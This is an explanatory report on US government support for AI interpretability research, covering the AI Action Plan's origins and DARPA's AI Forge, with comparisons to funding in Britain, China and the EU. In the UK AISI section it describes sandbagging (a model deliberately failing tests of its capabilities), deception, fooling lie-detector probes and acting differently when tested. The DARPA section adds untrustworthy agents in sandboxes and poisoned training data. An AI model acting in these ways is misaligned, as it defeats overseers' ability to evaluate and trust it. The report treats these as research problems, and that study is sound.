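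The Biden administration made larger changes in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. The update drops the old heading and treats explainability as one of several technical means of protecting values such as privacy and fairness. It uses "interpretability" to mean whether users can make sense of a system's behaviour in context, much as NIST does. A separate passage on generative AI calls for theoretical work on how such systems function, which is closer to what mechanistic interpretability researchers do.

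In 2019 the Trump administration reprinted the 2016 call for research on the long-term risks of AI systems that modify themselves, including ways to confine them during evaluation and check that they still follow their designers' goals. The AI Action Plan has no equivalent passage, and its reasons for supporting interpretability are closer to DARPA's reasons for XAI than to those in any of the three strategic plans.

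None of the three plans made explainability a condition for releasing an AI system. The Biden administration came closest to addressing this in 2023, when it listed as a research question how much testing would be enough before deploying systems that are "not fully explainable". It left regulation to other federal documents.

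## Who asked for interpretability to be in the plan?

The AI Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed White House officials to write a plan for doing so, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. OSTP took public suggestions from 6 February to 15 March. The official page for the consultation, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, has 10,068 responses.

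The White House published the plan about four months later. Its section on interpretability does not credit anyone for the ideas, but the submissions show which organisations wanted this research and which had other priorities.

### What eight organisations asked for in March

These eight submissions come from organisations that regularly take part in AI policy, though they cannot represent all 10,068. Three are from AI companies: Anthropic (2025), OpenAI (2025) and Google (2025). Four are from think tanks and advocacy groups: Institute for Progress (2025), Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and New America (2025). The eighth, Stanford HAI (2025), is from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

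| Organisation | Main requests | Closest it came to asking for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Data centres, open models, ambitious research projects, security testing | A national interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Secure and reliable AI, export controls, monitoring of new capabilities | "Explainability" as a topic for research centres at Energy Department laboratories |
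| Stanford HAI | Open models, research funding, transparency rules | One mention, as an example of what federally funded research improves |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Defences against biological and cyber attacks, reliable AI, talent | "New breakthroughs in the science of AI reliability" |
| New America | Testing, money for NIST, open models | Open models that outside experts can examine |
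| Anthropic | Security testing, export controls, protection against theft, energy | A description of its own systems as "interpretable" |
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure | Nothing |
| Google | Energy, lighter export rules, a single federal framework | Funding for basic AI research in general |

Only the Institute for Progress (IFP) devoted a separate recommendation to interpretability. It wanted defence agencies to coordinate the work, starting by specifying the kinds of explanation they needed. The government would then offer prizes for progress on different parts of the problem, such as finding circuits (groups of a network's components that do a job together). It would also promise to buy any method that met certain criteria. For example, the Air Force might commit to buying a tool that finds nine out of ten planted backdoors, and would pay nothing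 if nobody built one.

IFP argued that understanding models better would make it easier to control them, find hidden backdoors and learn what rival countries' systems can do. It might also let scientists extract unnoticed discoveries from networks. IFP said companies were investing less in this research because they were looking for commercial applications. It also argued that the opacity of current models was one of the things slowing their deployment in the military. The White House made nearly the same argument in July.

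The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked for more interpretability research than its single use of "explainability" suggests. One of its five priority research areas was how large language models learn from examples in a prompt, reason and gain abilities as they grow, and it cited as an example a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, a well-known work of mechanistic interpretability. IAPS also wanted OSTP to list critical AI security technologies in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The White House later used that plan to prioritise interpretability.

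Americans for Responsible Innovation did not name interpretability in any of its 26 recommendations in March, though its policy director placed it "at the heart" of the plan in July. The group said businesses would fully embrace AI only when it could reliably avoid major errors. To address this, it proposed a stronger AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), voluntary incident reporting, and whistleblower protection.

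The companies had other priorities too. Anthropic first asked that the government be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for national security risks. It then asked for tighter export controls, better security at AI companies, 50 more gigawatts of power for the industry by 2027, faster government adoption of AI, and better data on AI's economic effects. Anthropic did not ask for interpretability research, although it was already doing a good deal of it. OpenAI put relief from state AI laws first. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

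### Requests between March and July

Anthropic did ask for interpretability funding two months later, in a different consultation. On 29 April, OSTP requested comments on the strategic plan for AI research, with a deadline of 29 May. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported that Anthropic put continued federal funding for research first, particularly for mechanistic interpretability. The company wrote that the work should not be "confined to the private sector" and that government and universities should help develop the field. The administration had recently cancelled a number of NSF grants, some of them on AI, so continued funding could not be taken for granted.

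In its comments, IBM proposed that the government fund alternatives to the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and most other leading models, partly because transformers are hard to explain. IBM hoped for a kind of model that would be easier to understand, whereas Anthropic wanted researchers to understand the existing kind.

OSTP ran both consultations, and it announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it would also use the comments on the Action Plan when writing the strategic plan. Its staff could therefore have read Anthropic's request about eight weeks before the White House published the Action Plan, even though Anthropic had submitted it for another document.

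Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April. It raised the idea of requiring AI companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The duty on developers would have been light, since a company that did no such testing could presumably say so and still release its model. The White House did not include this requirement in the plan.

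The Federation's memo, by a fellow in its AI safety policy programme, has three requests of its own:

- The government should name interpretability as a priority in the next strategic plan for AI research, and Congress should then fund it through agencies such as DARPA and NSF.
- Agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would look for weaknesses in systems used for high-stakes work and try to fix them.
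- Agencies that buy AI for such work should prefer systems that people understand better, for instance by treating poor understanding as part of the cost.

The memo explains how a line in a strategic plan could lead to funding. Once the plan names a priority, OMB can tell agencies to align their budgets with it. The agencies then include the research in their requests to Congress, and if Congress approves the money, the agencies can award grants. The process can fail at several points, all of which come after a heading in the Action Plan.

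The third request is the hardest to carry out. An agency cannot prefer the more interpretable of two systems without a way to compare them, and the fellow acknowledged that ranking companies' efforts was "currently challenging". The White House adopted something close to the first request but nothing like the third. It also chose DARPA, NSF and CAISI for its research programme, the three agencies the fellow had suggested for the research agreements.

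The match is weak evidence that the memo influenced the plan, because the three are fairly obvious choices. The fellow also calls the center CAISI, a name it received only in June 2025, and does not mention the Action Plan, so the memo probably came out within about seven weeks before the plan, which left little time for influence.

CNAS (2025), from a national security think tank, appeared on 23 June. It urged agencies to fund "fundamental advances in AI robustness, reliability, interpretability, and explainability" under the heading of national security. This too closely resembles the Action Plan, which followed soon after. CNAS may have influenced the drafters in their last month of work, or it may have been using language that was already common among people working on the subject.

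### Advice that Congress had already received

The argument that opaque AI would go unused was at least four years old by then. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body that Congress created, warned in its 2021 final report that if AI systems were unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. The commission recommended more federal spending on research to make AI systems interpretable, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

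A bipartisan House task force on AI made a weaker version of the argument in December 2024. In a passage that New America quotes, the task force called trust "a necessary component" for the widespread adoption of AI. But trust can come from things other than interpretability. New America argued for evaluations by comparing AI to bridges and medicines, which people trust because someone has tested them rigorously.

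### Four explanations

Lobbying by AI companies is the least supported explanation. None of the three companies asked for interpretability research in March, and Anthropic's request in May was about a different document. On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations, such as faster permits for energy projects and wider government use of AI, reflected its March submission. It praised the interpretability section separately and did not suggest that the idea had come from its submission, which it would have had good reason to do if it wanted credit for its influence.

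The documents do show that companies got much of what they asked for elsewhere. OpenAI and Google wanted protection from state AI laws, and the White House proposed to limit AI funding for states whose rules it considered too burdensome. Even there, the administration already disliked regulation and might have made the proposal without the companies' requests.

Think tanks have a better claim, because IFP and IAPS both made requests four months before the White House adopted similar ideas. IFP asked for a large interpretability effort led by defence agencies, and IAPS asked OSTP to put AI security research in the strategic plan. The drafters left out IFP's prizes and purchase commitments, and gave no sign of an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The documents do not show that any drafter got the idea from a think tank.

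Similar wording is weak evidence in any case, because people who write to a government tend to use its language. The Federation's fellow describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety and lists scheming by AI systems among the possible problems. But the memo's title refers to promoting "U.S. Technological Leadership", and its argument is mostly about adopting AI faster. It also quotes the director of OSTP in support. Officials may find such a memo persuasive partly because it repeats what the administration has already said.

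The long-standing defence interest explains more of the section's content. DARPA started its explainable AI programme in 2017 because analysts and operators could not tell when to rely on their software, and the commission gave Congress much the same reason in 2021. The White House's paragraph ends with national security, and its main instruction is to DARPA. The federal research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 had all included explainability, so leaving it out of the Action Plan would have been more surprising than including it.

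But defence interest does not explain why the White House gave interpretability its own heading, or why it chose that word. DARPA had deliberately preferred "explainable", and the 2016 and 2019 research plans also used that term in their headings. The Action Plan is about why a large language model produces a particular output, and people who study such models, including those at Anthropic and IFP, usually call this "interpretability". The drafters had probably been reading or talking to some of them. That would fit the think-tank explanation, but it would fit equally well with a drafter having followed the research independently.

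The drafters' own convictions are the hardest explanation to test from submissions. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan as an adviser at OSTP, could have favoured interpretability research before reading any comments. The Federation of American Scientists cites remarks in which Kratsios, the OSTP director, called for creative ways to fund research so that scientists could develop new theories and put them into practice. He also wanted the government to be an early adopter of American technology. Both views are compatible with the interpretability section, but Kratsios could have used the same remarks to justify funding for quantum computing or new batteries.

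## What has the US government done since the plan?

The AI Action Plan called for three things on interpretability: a research programme led by DARPA, priority in the next national strategic plan for AI research, and a hackathon. DARPA and NSF developed the research programme jointly, with help from CAISI, and launched it publicly in June 2026 as AI Forge.

### How DARPA chose the research problems

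In January 2026, about six months after the White House published the plan, DARPA held a workshop to decide which problems the programme should address. Participants included eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The agency also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. DARPA does not mention any university researchers at the workshop, although it wants universities to do the research.

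The companies and agencies agreed on 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA published them on 1 June 2026 with a request for information, which agencies use to find out who could do a piece of work before offering any money. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave universities three weeks to send one response each, of up to eight pages. DARPA asked them to rank the three research areas by interest, describe their ties to defence contractors, and say whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected.

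DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of urgent demand. Responding did not commit a university to anything, and any university with AI researchers had a reason to respond because DARPA was using the responses to build a list of possible partners.

DARPA justifies spending public money on this research by arguing that companies will not do it by themselves. The programme manager, Marge (2026), argued in *Frontier AI for National Security* that commercial AI optimizes for speed and usefulness, whereas national security needs trust that people can verify, and that the market "will not solve this organically". This argument fits some of DARPA's challenges better than others. One challenge involves agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) working across several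 levels of classified information without leaking anything between them, which few businesses need. But AI companies sell agents to ordinary businesses, and a business whose agent deletes the wrong files will want to know why. Companies have a commercial reason to work on problems like that, though perhaps less reason to publish what they find.

DARPA also expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The White House made the same argument in 2025, but DARPA calls it a hypothesis. DARPA's guide for researchers sets out other measures of success: new techniques, a lasting partnership between government and industry, common standards and credible benchmarks. The programme could achieve all of these without anyone learning whether agencies adopt AI sooner because of the research.

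### Five interpretability challenges

DARPA says it wants "operational interpretability", meaning methods that work at scale, suit particular users' needs and perform well on tests that resemble real missions. The five challenges under that heading involve very different kinds of research.

The one closest to mechanistic interpretability is about causes inside the network. Suppose researchers find that activity in one part of an image model rises whenever a picture contains a warship. The activity may cause the model to report a warship, or it may be a by-product. The researchers can find out by changing the activity and seeing whether the report changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "Texas" for "California". DARPA wants to turn experiments like this from academic demonstrations into tools that let an operator predict how a model will behave under stress. It also mentions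 studying models trained on scientific data to extract ideas that scientists have missed, which IFP had suggested in its submission to the White House.

The challenge on long sequences of events rules out looking inside the model. Suppose an AI agent manages fuel deliveries for the military. On Monday it reads a report with the wrong stock level for one depot and saves the figure in its notes. On Friday it sends the fuel to the wrong base. Friday's decision looks sensible given the notes, so studying that decision alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. An investigator with a full record of the week could rerun it many times, correcting a different input each time, until the fuel went to the right place.

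This kind of investigation suits a government that buys commercial models, because the supplier can keep the weights private. It would show that the stock report led to the error, but not why the model used an implausible figure without checking it, or whether the model would do so again with a different kind of report.

Another challenge is to automate explanations, because experts who study each model by hand cannot keep up with the number and size of models. DARPA wants systems that can explain the same behaviour in different ways to different users and handle images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. It also wants the explanations to be verified continuously. Verifying explanations may be harder than producing them, because a system that produces thousands a day would need an automatic check, which DARPA's XAI teams never had.

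In its challenge on agents, DARPA replaces the question of why a model produced a particular word with "Why did the system take this sequence of actions?" An agent sets itself goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, and a mistake at any of these stages can affect the later ones. DARPA suggests building behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, so that investigators can recognise them quickly, and tracing an agent's odd behaviour to a particular part of its training. Researchers could study the agent's behaviour, its internal workings, or both.

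The remaining challenge concerns AI systems that do science better than human experts can. If such a system proposes a new battery material, it may take years of laboratory work to find out whether the material performs as predicted. DARPA wants to judge such proposals sooner by combining assessments from human experts and automated judges, and to test whether the automated judges are reliable. The result would be a package of evidence that other scientists could check. Of the five challenges, this one has the least to do with interpretability, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what happened inside the network that wrote it.

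The kind of model access researchers get may affect which of these challenges attract good proposals. According to Marge, companies contribute computing power and credits for frontier models. Such credits usually don't include access to a model's weights or internal activity. If these credits don't either, a team studying causes inside the network would have to use a model with published weights, then argue that its findings also hold for the commercial models the military uses. A team working on the fuel-delivery kind of problem wouldn't have this difficulty.

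The control challenges cover models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, records of where a system's parts came from, containment and correction of agents, and tests that predict how an agent will perform in the field. The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt to a system's defences, groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, systems that keep learning while in use, and better ways to measure resistance to attack.

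In these two lists, DARPA raises some concerns that the White House left out of the interpretability section of its plan. DARPA wants to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". It asks researchers who design sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an agent can do, to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. It also wants tests that still work when a capable agent has learned it is being tested. These concerns are familiar to AI safety researchers, but DARPA describes them in terms of missions and operators, which may have made them easier for military agencies to accept.

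### From application to award

A nonprofit research organisation, Riverside Research, administers the forum through which universities apply for AI Forge money. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the forum's online platform, explains how a team gets a project:

1. The university joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends its members the call for proposals.
2. The university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
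3. A governing council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day", where they present their ideas in person or by video.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA leads the governing council and NSF co-leads it, according to Marge. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors for the whole programme, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. They include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command and IARPA, which ran the TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors. None of the sponsors is a health agency, although the White House also wanted healthcare to adopt AI faster.

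The limit of one abstract per university keeps the council's reading manageable, but it forces large universities to choose between research groups. The forum's 129 institutions include MIT, Berkeley, and Northeastern, where the National Deep Inference Fabric is based. If a university has one strong group working on interpretability and another on robustness, only one can apply in each cycle. The university's choice may depend on which group has better connections with the administration, or on which challenge seems easiest to win.

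Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories cannot take part. Companies can join a university's team as subcontractors if Riverside Research agrees.

DARPA does, however, want teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, and it told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to take part. A tool for tracing an agent's mistakes would then be available to hospitals and banks as well as the Army. It would also be available to China, which DARPA presumably accepts in order to work with universities.

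In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including salaries, students, travel, subcontractors and university overheads. Teams estimate computing costs separately, and these don't count towards the cap, which helps teams that study large networks.

Twelve months is short for this kind of research compared with the four years DARPA's XAI programme had. A one-year project could extend a method that already works on small models, or build a tool from existing techniques. It is less likely to lead to a new way of understanding networks, since a team may need much of the year to discover that its first idea is wrong. DARPA expects to issue a new call about every six months, so successful teams may be able to apply again, but their proposals would have to fit the challenges listed at that time.

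GovSignals has announced that the first cycle is closed. On the forum's site, it lists no active projects and no published results, and neither DARPA nor GovSignals names a winning team on its pages about the programme. The count is undated and appears beside CAISI's old name, so it may be out of date. Projects could not begin before the summer of 2026, and one that began then would not finish until the summer of 2027.

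### A shorter list for the second cycle

DARPA had promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is much shorter. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas, of which only AI Assurance is new.

| Area | Challenges in cycle 1 | Challenges in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
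| AI Assurance | none | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Interpretability's share of the listed challenges has fallen from a third to less than a quarter. Its funding won't necessarily fall, because the council can fund several projects on one challenge. The two new challenges, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them, are also broader. A team that wanted to study causes inside the network in the first cycle could probably submit much the same proposal under the second of these. The challenge of judging scientific results is now under AI Assurance.

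The shift in emphasis towards failures may matter more than the numbers. The White House's 2025 complaint about unexplained outputs covered both good and bad ones, but both new interpretability challenges are about failures. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, like the one that recognised fish by the angler's fingers, and an investigator who waits for a failure will learn this too late. The challenge on predicting failures could include work on such models, but a team would have to argue that its work belongs there.

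DARPA also added a challenge on controlling AI that does research and runs experiments on its own. This had been only an example in the first list's section on sandboxes.

The second list came out within months of the first call, so it cannot reflect results from the first cycle's projects, which last a year. Frequent revision lets DARPA keep up with a field in which models change quickly, but a university research group may spend several years building expertise in a problem that then drops off the list. GovSignals said that the schedule for the next cycle would appear on 23 October 2026.

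### What the programme might cost

DARPA's guide and request for information don't give a total budget, but the cap of $1.5 million per project allows a rough estimate. If, for illustration, the council chose ten projects in each of two cycles a year and every project cost the full amount, the awards made each year would total $30 million.

10 projects × 2 cycles × $1.5 million = $30 million a year

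*Super Intelligence*, NSF's overview of its AI work, puts the agency's AI spending at over $700 million a year. For scale, AI Forge would cost about 4% of that, though not all of its funding has to come from NSF.

Ten projects per cycle is probably too many. In June DARPA expected "several" awards a year. On the other hand, a later cycle could have a higher cap, because DARPA's original range went up to $3 million and beyond. The estimate changes a good deal with these assumptions:

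| Projects a year | Cost of each | Total a year | Compared with NSF's $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.5 million | $9 million | 1.3% |
| 20 | $1.5 million | $30 million | 4.3% |
| 20 | $3 million | $60 million | 8.6% |

These totals cover all the research areas and exclude computing, which could add a lot. If interpretability got a third of the $30 million, in line with its share of the first list of challenges, it would receive $10 million a year, slightly more than the single $9 million grant that set up the National Deep Inference Fabric.

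The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which supports the use of AI in science, chose 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Even in the generous illustration, AI Forge would choose 20. The two programmes have different aims, and projects can vary greatly in size, but the government is supporting many more projects that use AI than AI Forge is likely to support to understand it.

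### The strategic plan and the hackathon

Prioritising interpretability in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan could eventually matter more than AI Forge, because the plan guides research spending across the government, while AI Forge is one programme that DARPA could end.

Progress was slow at first. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, where the OSTP director, Michael Kratsios, was the only witness. The background paper for members, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), listed the new strategic plan among the White House's recommendations. The only step towards it that the committee reported was an April 2025 request for public comments on a "2025" strategic plan, made three months before the Action Plan came out.

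The committee's paper does not mention the hackathon. It covers only some of the recommendations, so the omission shows only that the staff did not consider the hackathon one of the main things to discuss with Kratsios. The hackathon was always the easiest of the three actions to neglect because no department was in charge of it.

AI Forge's Pitch Day does not replace a hackathon, because teams there only propose research. A hackathon would also be open to people whose universities chose another team to represent them.

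### What Congress was considering

The committee held the January hearing as part of preparing a bill to reauthorise the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That law directs NSF to fund AI research and education and gave OSTP the job of coordinating federal work on AI. A new version could make interpretability a lasting duty of the research agencies, which a White House plan cannot do.

The committee's definitions would matter if such a law adopted them. In its paper for the hearing, the committee defined interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, which is close to what researchers mean. It defined AI control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", whereas DARPA's definition is about systems doing what people intend. The two definitions overlap, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction and then stops when told to is still under human control, even though it has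 not done what anyone intended. A law written in the committee's terms would put more weight on people's ability to stop a system and less on whether the system does what they intend.

The bills that the committee linked to the Action Plan dealt with other subjects. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the committee passed in 2024, would authorise a center like CAISI to evaluate AI systems. The CREATE AI Act would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power and data. Other bills covered AI education and the screening of synthetic DNA. The CREATE AI Act would probably do the most for interpretability, because it would help university researchers study large models.

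By the time of the hearing, NSF had already put large sums into other parts of the Action Plan. It had offered up to $100 million for a network of automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, and committed $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open AI models for science. The chipmaker NVIDIA was adding $77 million to that project. At $30 million a year, AI Forge would take two and a half years to spend the $75 million NSF committed there.

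Still, some of the money for open models may help people who study how networks work. The project's models are to be fully open, so researchers anywhere will be able to examine the weights and run experiments like the Texas and California one without asking a company for access. The House Science Committee presented the project as a way to speed up American science and did not mention that benefit.

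## Do other governments back interpretability research too?

Britain, China and the European Union also fund research into why AI systems produce their outputs. They usually call this work "explainable AI", a label that has covered projects as different as testing doctors' software and designing fusion reactors. EU law also requires companies to explain some AI decisions to the people affected.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

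Two British public bodies fund interpretability research, for different reasons. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government team that tests advanced models, wants to know whether a model is deceiving its testers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, wants businesses and public services to trust AI enough to use it.

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it announced a new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), to stress security risks, and on 6 May it released the institute's research agenda, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes eleven areas of work, from cyberattacks to the ways AI can influence people. Interpretability is a tool in three of these areas, namely autonomous systems, control and alignment (getting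 AI systems to pursue what people intend), but is not an area of its own.

The autonomous systems team worries about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. For example, a model that can write working malware might recognise that AISI is testing it and hand in code that doesn't run, just as a model without the skill would. AISI is therefore studying whether probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, can detect deception that isn't visible in its answers. It plans to compare probes with methods that use only the outputs, since it expects each to have advantages in different situations.

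The alignment team is asking a narrower question than many interpretability researchers, namely whether any input would make a given model behave maliciously, and if so, which. If researchers could find any such inputs by examining the network's internals, developers could train the model on them before releasing it. AISI likes this problem partly because solving it would help "without requiring full neural network decompilation", that is, without turning the whole network into something like readable source code.

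AISI also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. The government launched it with over £15 million on 30 July 2025, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers gave reasons similar to the American ones, such as national security and the need for people to trust AI before they adopt it. But AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also warned there that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", a concern that the White House left out of its paragraph on interpretability.

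By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. Only part of this is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and the Australian government. A Canadian public programme supports four Canadian researchers' projects, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute that employs two of them.

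The fund has a section on interpretability, among research areas that run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The questions in UK AISI's *Interpretability* are mostly about deception:

- **Lie detectors.** AISI asks whether a probe that detects lies in today's models would still work on more capable ones. It also asks what happens if developers train a model against the probe, since the model might learn to fool it instead of learning to be honest.
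- **What a probe has found.** A model talking to someone who believes the earth is flat may represent both the truth and the user's belief. A probe that picked up the wrong one would give false readings.
- **Unfamiliar ideas.** A network that plays chess better than any person may use concepts that no person has. AISI suggests testing current methods on such systems, because future models may be like that in many fields.
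- **Awareness of tests.** Researchers could try to find and change the activity that tracks whether the model thinks it is in a test, then see whether it behaves differently.

It is hard to say how much of the £27 million went to interpretability research. AISI described three of the winning projects when it announced the grants, and none of them is mainly about a network's internal parts. One is building an AI system whose components check each other in ordinary language, which would make its reasoning easier to inspect. Another applies economists' theories of incentives to AI, and the third tries to make the results of training more predictable. The average grant is £450,000, so if, for illustration, one project in ten were on interpretability, those projects would receive about £2.7 million in total. I doubt the true proportion is very high. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, AISI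 wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate, and interpretability was already popular with them.

The fund may not continue in this form. In February AISI expected to open a second round in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. AISI also does some interpretability work itself. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertises research posts on the Model Transparency team, with a deadline of 7 June 2026. The researchers' duties include using probes and similar methods to detect misalignment that behavioural tests would miss.

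### A £10 million British call for explainable AI

UKRI has made a much clearer commitment. In August 2026 it published a call for proposals, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, for research that could bring a "step change" in explainability, and offered up to £10 million over two years. Applications closed on 20 October, and the projects are to start on 1 February 2027.

UKRI planned about 20 grants of up to £500,000 each, or up to about £10 million in total, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). The UK Energy Research Centre's notice of the call, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives a larger total of £12.05 million because it counts the full cost of each project, which can be up to £602,500. UKRI pays only 80% of that cost, and the university generally pays the rest.

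20 projects × £602,500 = £12.05 million in full costs

20 projects × £482,000 = £9.64 million from UKRI

UKRI lists mechanistic interpretability as one of five examples of the research it has in mind. The others are fitting explanations to outputs afterwards, as LIME does; tracing a system's steps, including its use of tools; designing systems that are understandable from the start; and measuring how uncertain an output is. Applicants don't have to choose from the list, and UKRI has set no quota for any item, so the whole £10 million could in principle go to projects that don't examine a network's internals.

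UKRI's terms suit risky research better than those of AI Forge, whose projects last 12 months. UKRI gives researchers up to 24 months and does not expect them to produce a new model or company, or even to meet every goal. Unusually, applicants review each other's proposals, with up to eight reviews for each, and UKRI ranks the proposals by those reviews without an expert panel. UKRI describes the call as a pilot and hopes to run more on other AI topics if budgets allow.

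UKRI's reasons are mostly economic. It argues that worries about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have become barriers to trust, regulation and adoption in fields such as healthcare and finance, and it wants Britain to become an "AI maker rather than AI taker". In its strategy, which the OECD dates to February 2026 in its entry on the *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), UKRI says it wants its research to make Britain a global leader by 2031 in explainable AI and several other kinds of AI, such as AI agents. The strategy covers over £1.6 billion of funding aimed at the AI sector, and the explainability call is about 0.6% of that.

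The two British bodies could judge the same research differently. An explanation that satisfies a hospital's doctors might not help AISI, which needs methods that work even when the model is deceptive.

### China's research programme and safety framework

In 2017, the year DARPA started work on its XAI programme, China's State Council published a national AI plan that called for systems with high interpretability and a strong ability to generalise beyond their training data.

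The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main state funder of basic research, has a programme with nearly the same goals. Its name translates as "Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods". The foundation's guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), describes deep learning as not robust, hard to explain and heavily dependent on data. The foundation wants the programme to train Chinese researchers and support China's leading position in international competition over science and technology.

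For 2026, the foundation planned to fund about five projects at around 2 million yuan each and about four at 3 to 5 million yuan each, all for three years.

5 × 2 million + 4 × (3 to 5 million) = 22 to 30 million yuan

That is roughly $3 million to $4 million. The 2022 plan was larger, at 34 to 44 million yuan. In that year's guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, the foundation offered 20 to 25 small exploratory grants and six to eight large ones. By 2026 it no longer offered the exploratory grants.

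Of the eleven topics that the foundation listed for 2026, only one is mainly about understanding how neural networks work. It covers why models improve in such a regular way as they grow, why a network sometimes memorises its data and sometimes learns to reason, and why training can suddenly become unstable. Researchers must check their answers on models with at least a billion parameters. Even this project must produce a new type of network that performs better than the standard one. If it receives one of the four larger grants, it will have about 15% of the year's money.

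Most of the other topics apply AI to science and engineering. They include the design of stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), aircraft and space engines, quantum physics, and a model for examining tissue samples from at least 500,000 patients. Several of these projects would build known physical laws into a network, so that it could only produce designs that conserve energy, for example. This makes the outputs easier to trust and resembles UKRI's category of systems that are understandable from the start. But an engineer still wouldn't know why the network produced this design rather than one of the thousands of others that obey the same laws.

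China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, supports the research for safety reasons instead. It lists poor explainability among the risks that come from models themselves, because people struggle to correct a black box's mistakes or establish who is responsible for them. It calls for research on the transparency of AI decisions and on ways to correct mistakes. The framework is guidance and has no budget. A revised version in September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control and made preventing it a principle of AI governance. China, like Britain, therefore has one body that presents explainability as a route to scientific leadership and another that presents it as a matter of safety.

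### Research money and legal duties in the European Union

The EU funds explainability research through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. A 2024 call titled *Explainable and Robust AI* offered €15 million, enough for about two large projects. The European Research Council has also funded individual scientists, including Fosca Giannotti, an Italian computer scientist who received about €2.5 million to study ways of explaining AI decisions.

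The EU's legal duties are better known. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", so it would cover the lender with the neural network. The company that makes the network must design it so that the lender can interpret its output and use it properly. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027.

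A person the lender turns down can also ask for an explanation, which must be a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The lender might reply that the system gave the application a score of 7, that the lender required 10, that two missed payments mattered most, and that a member of staff reviewed the case and agreed. That could well be enough, even if nobody at the lender or the software company knows how the network arrived at 7.

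The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to label certain artificial images, audio and video. A company can meet these requirements without explaining anything about how its system works.

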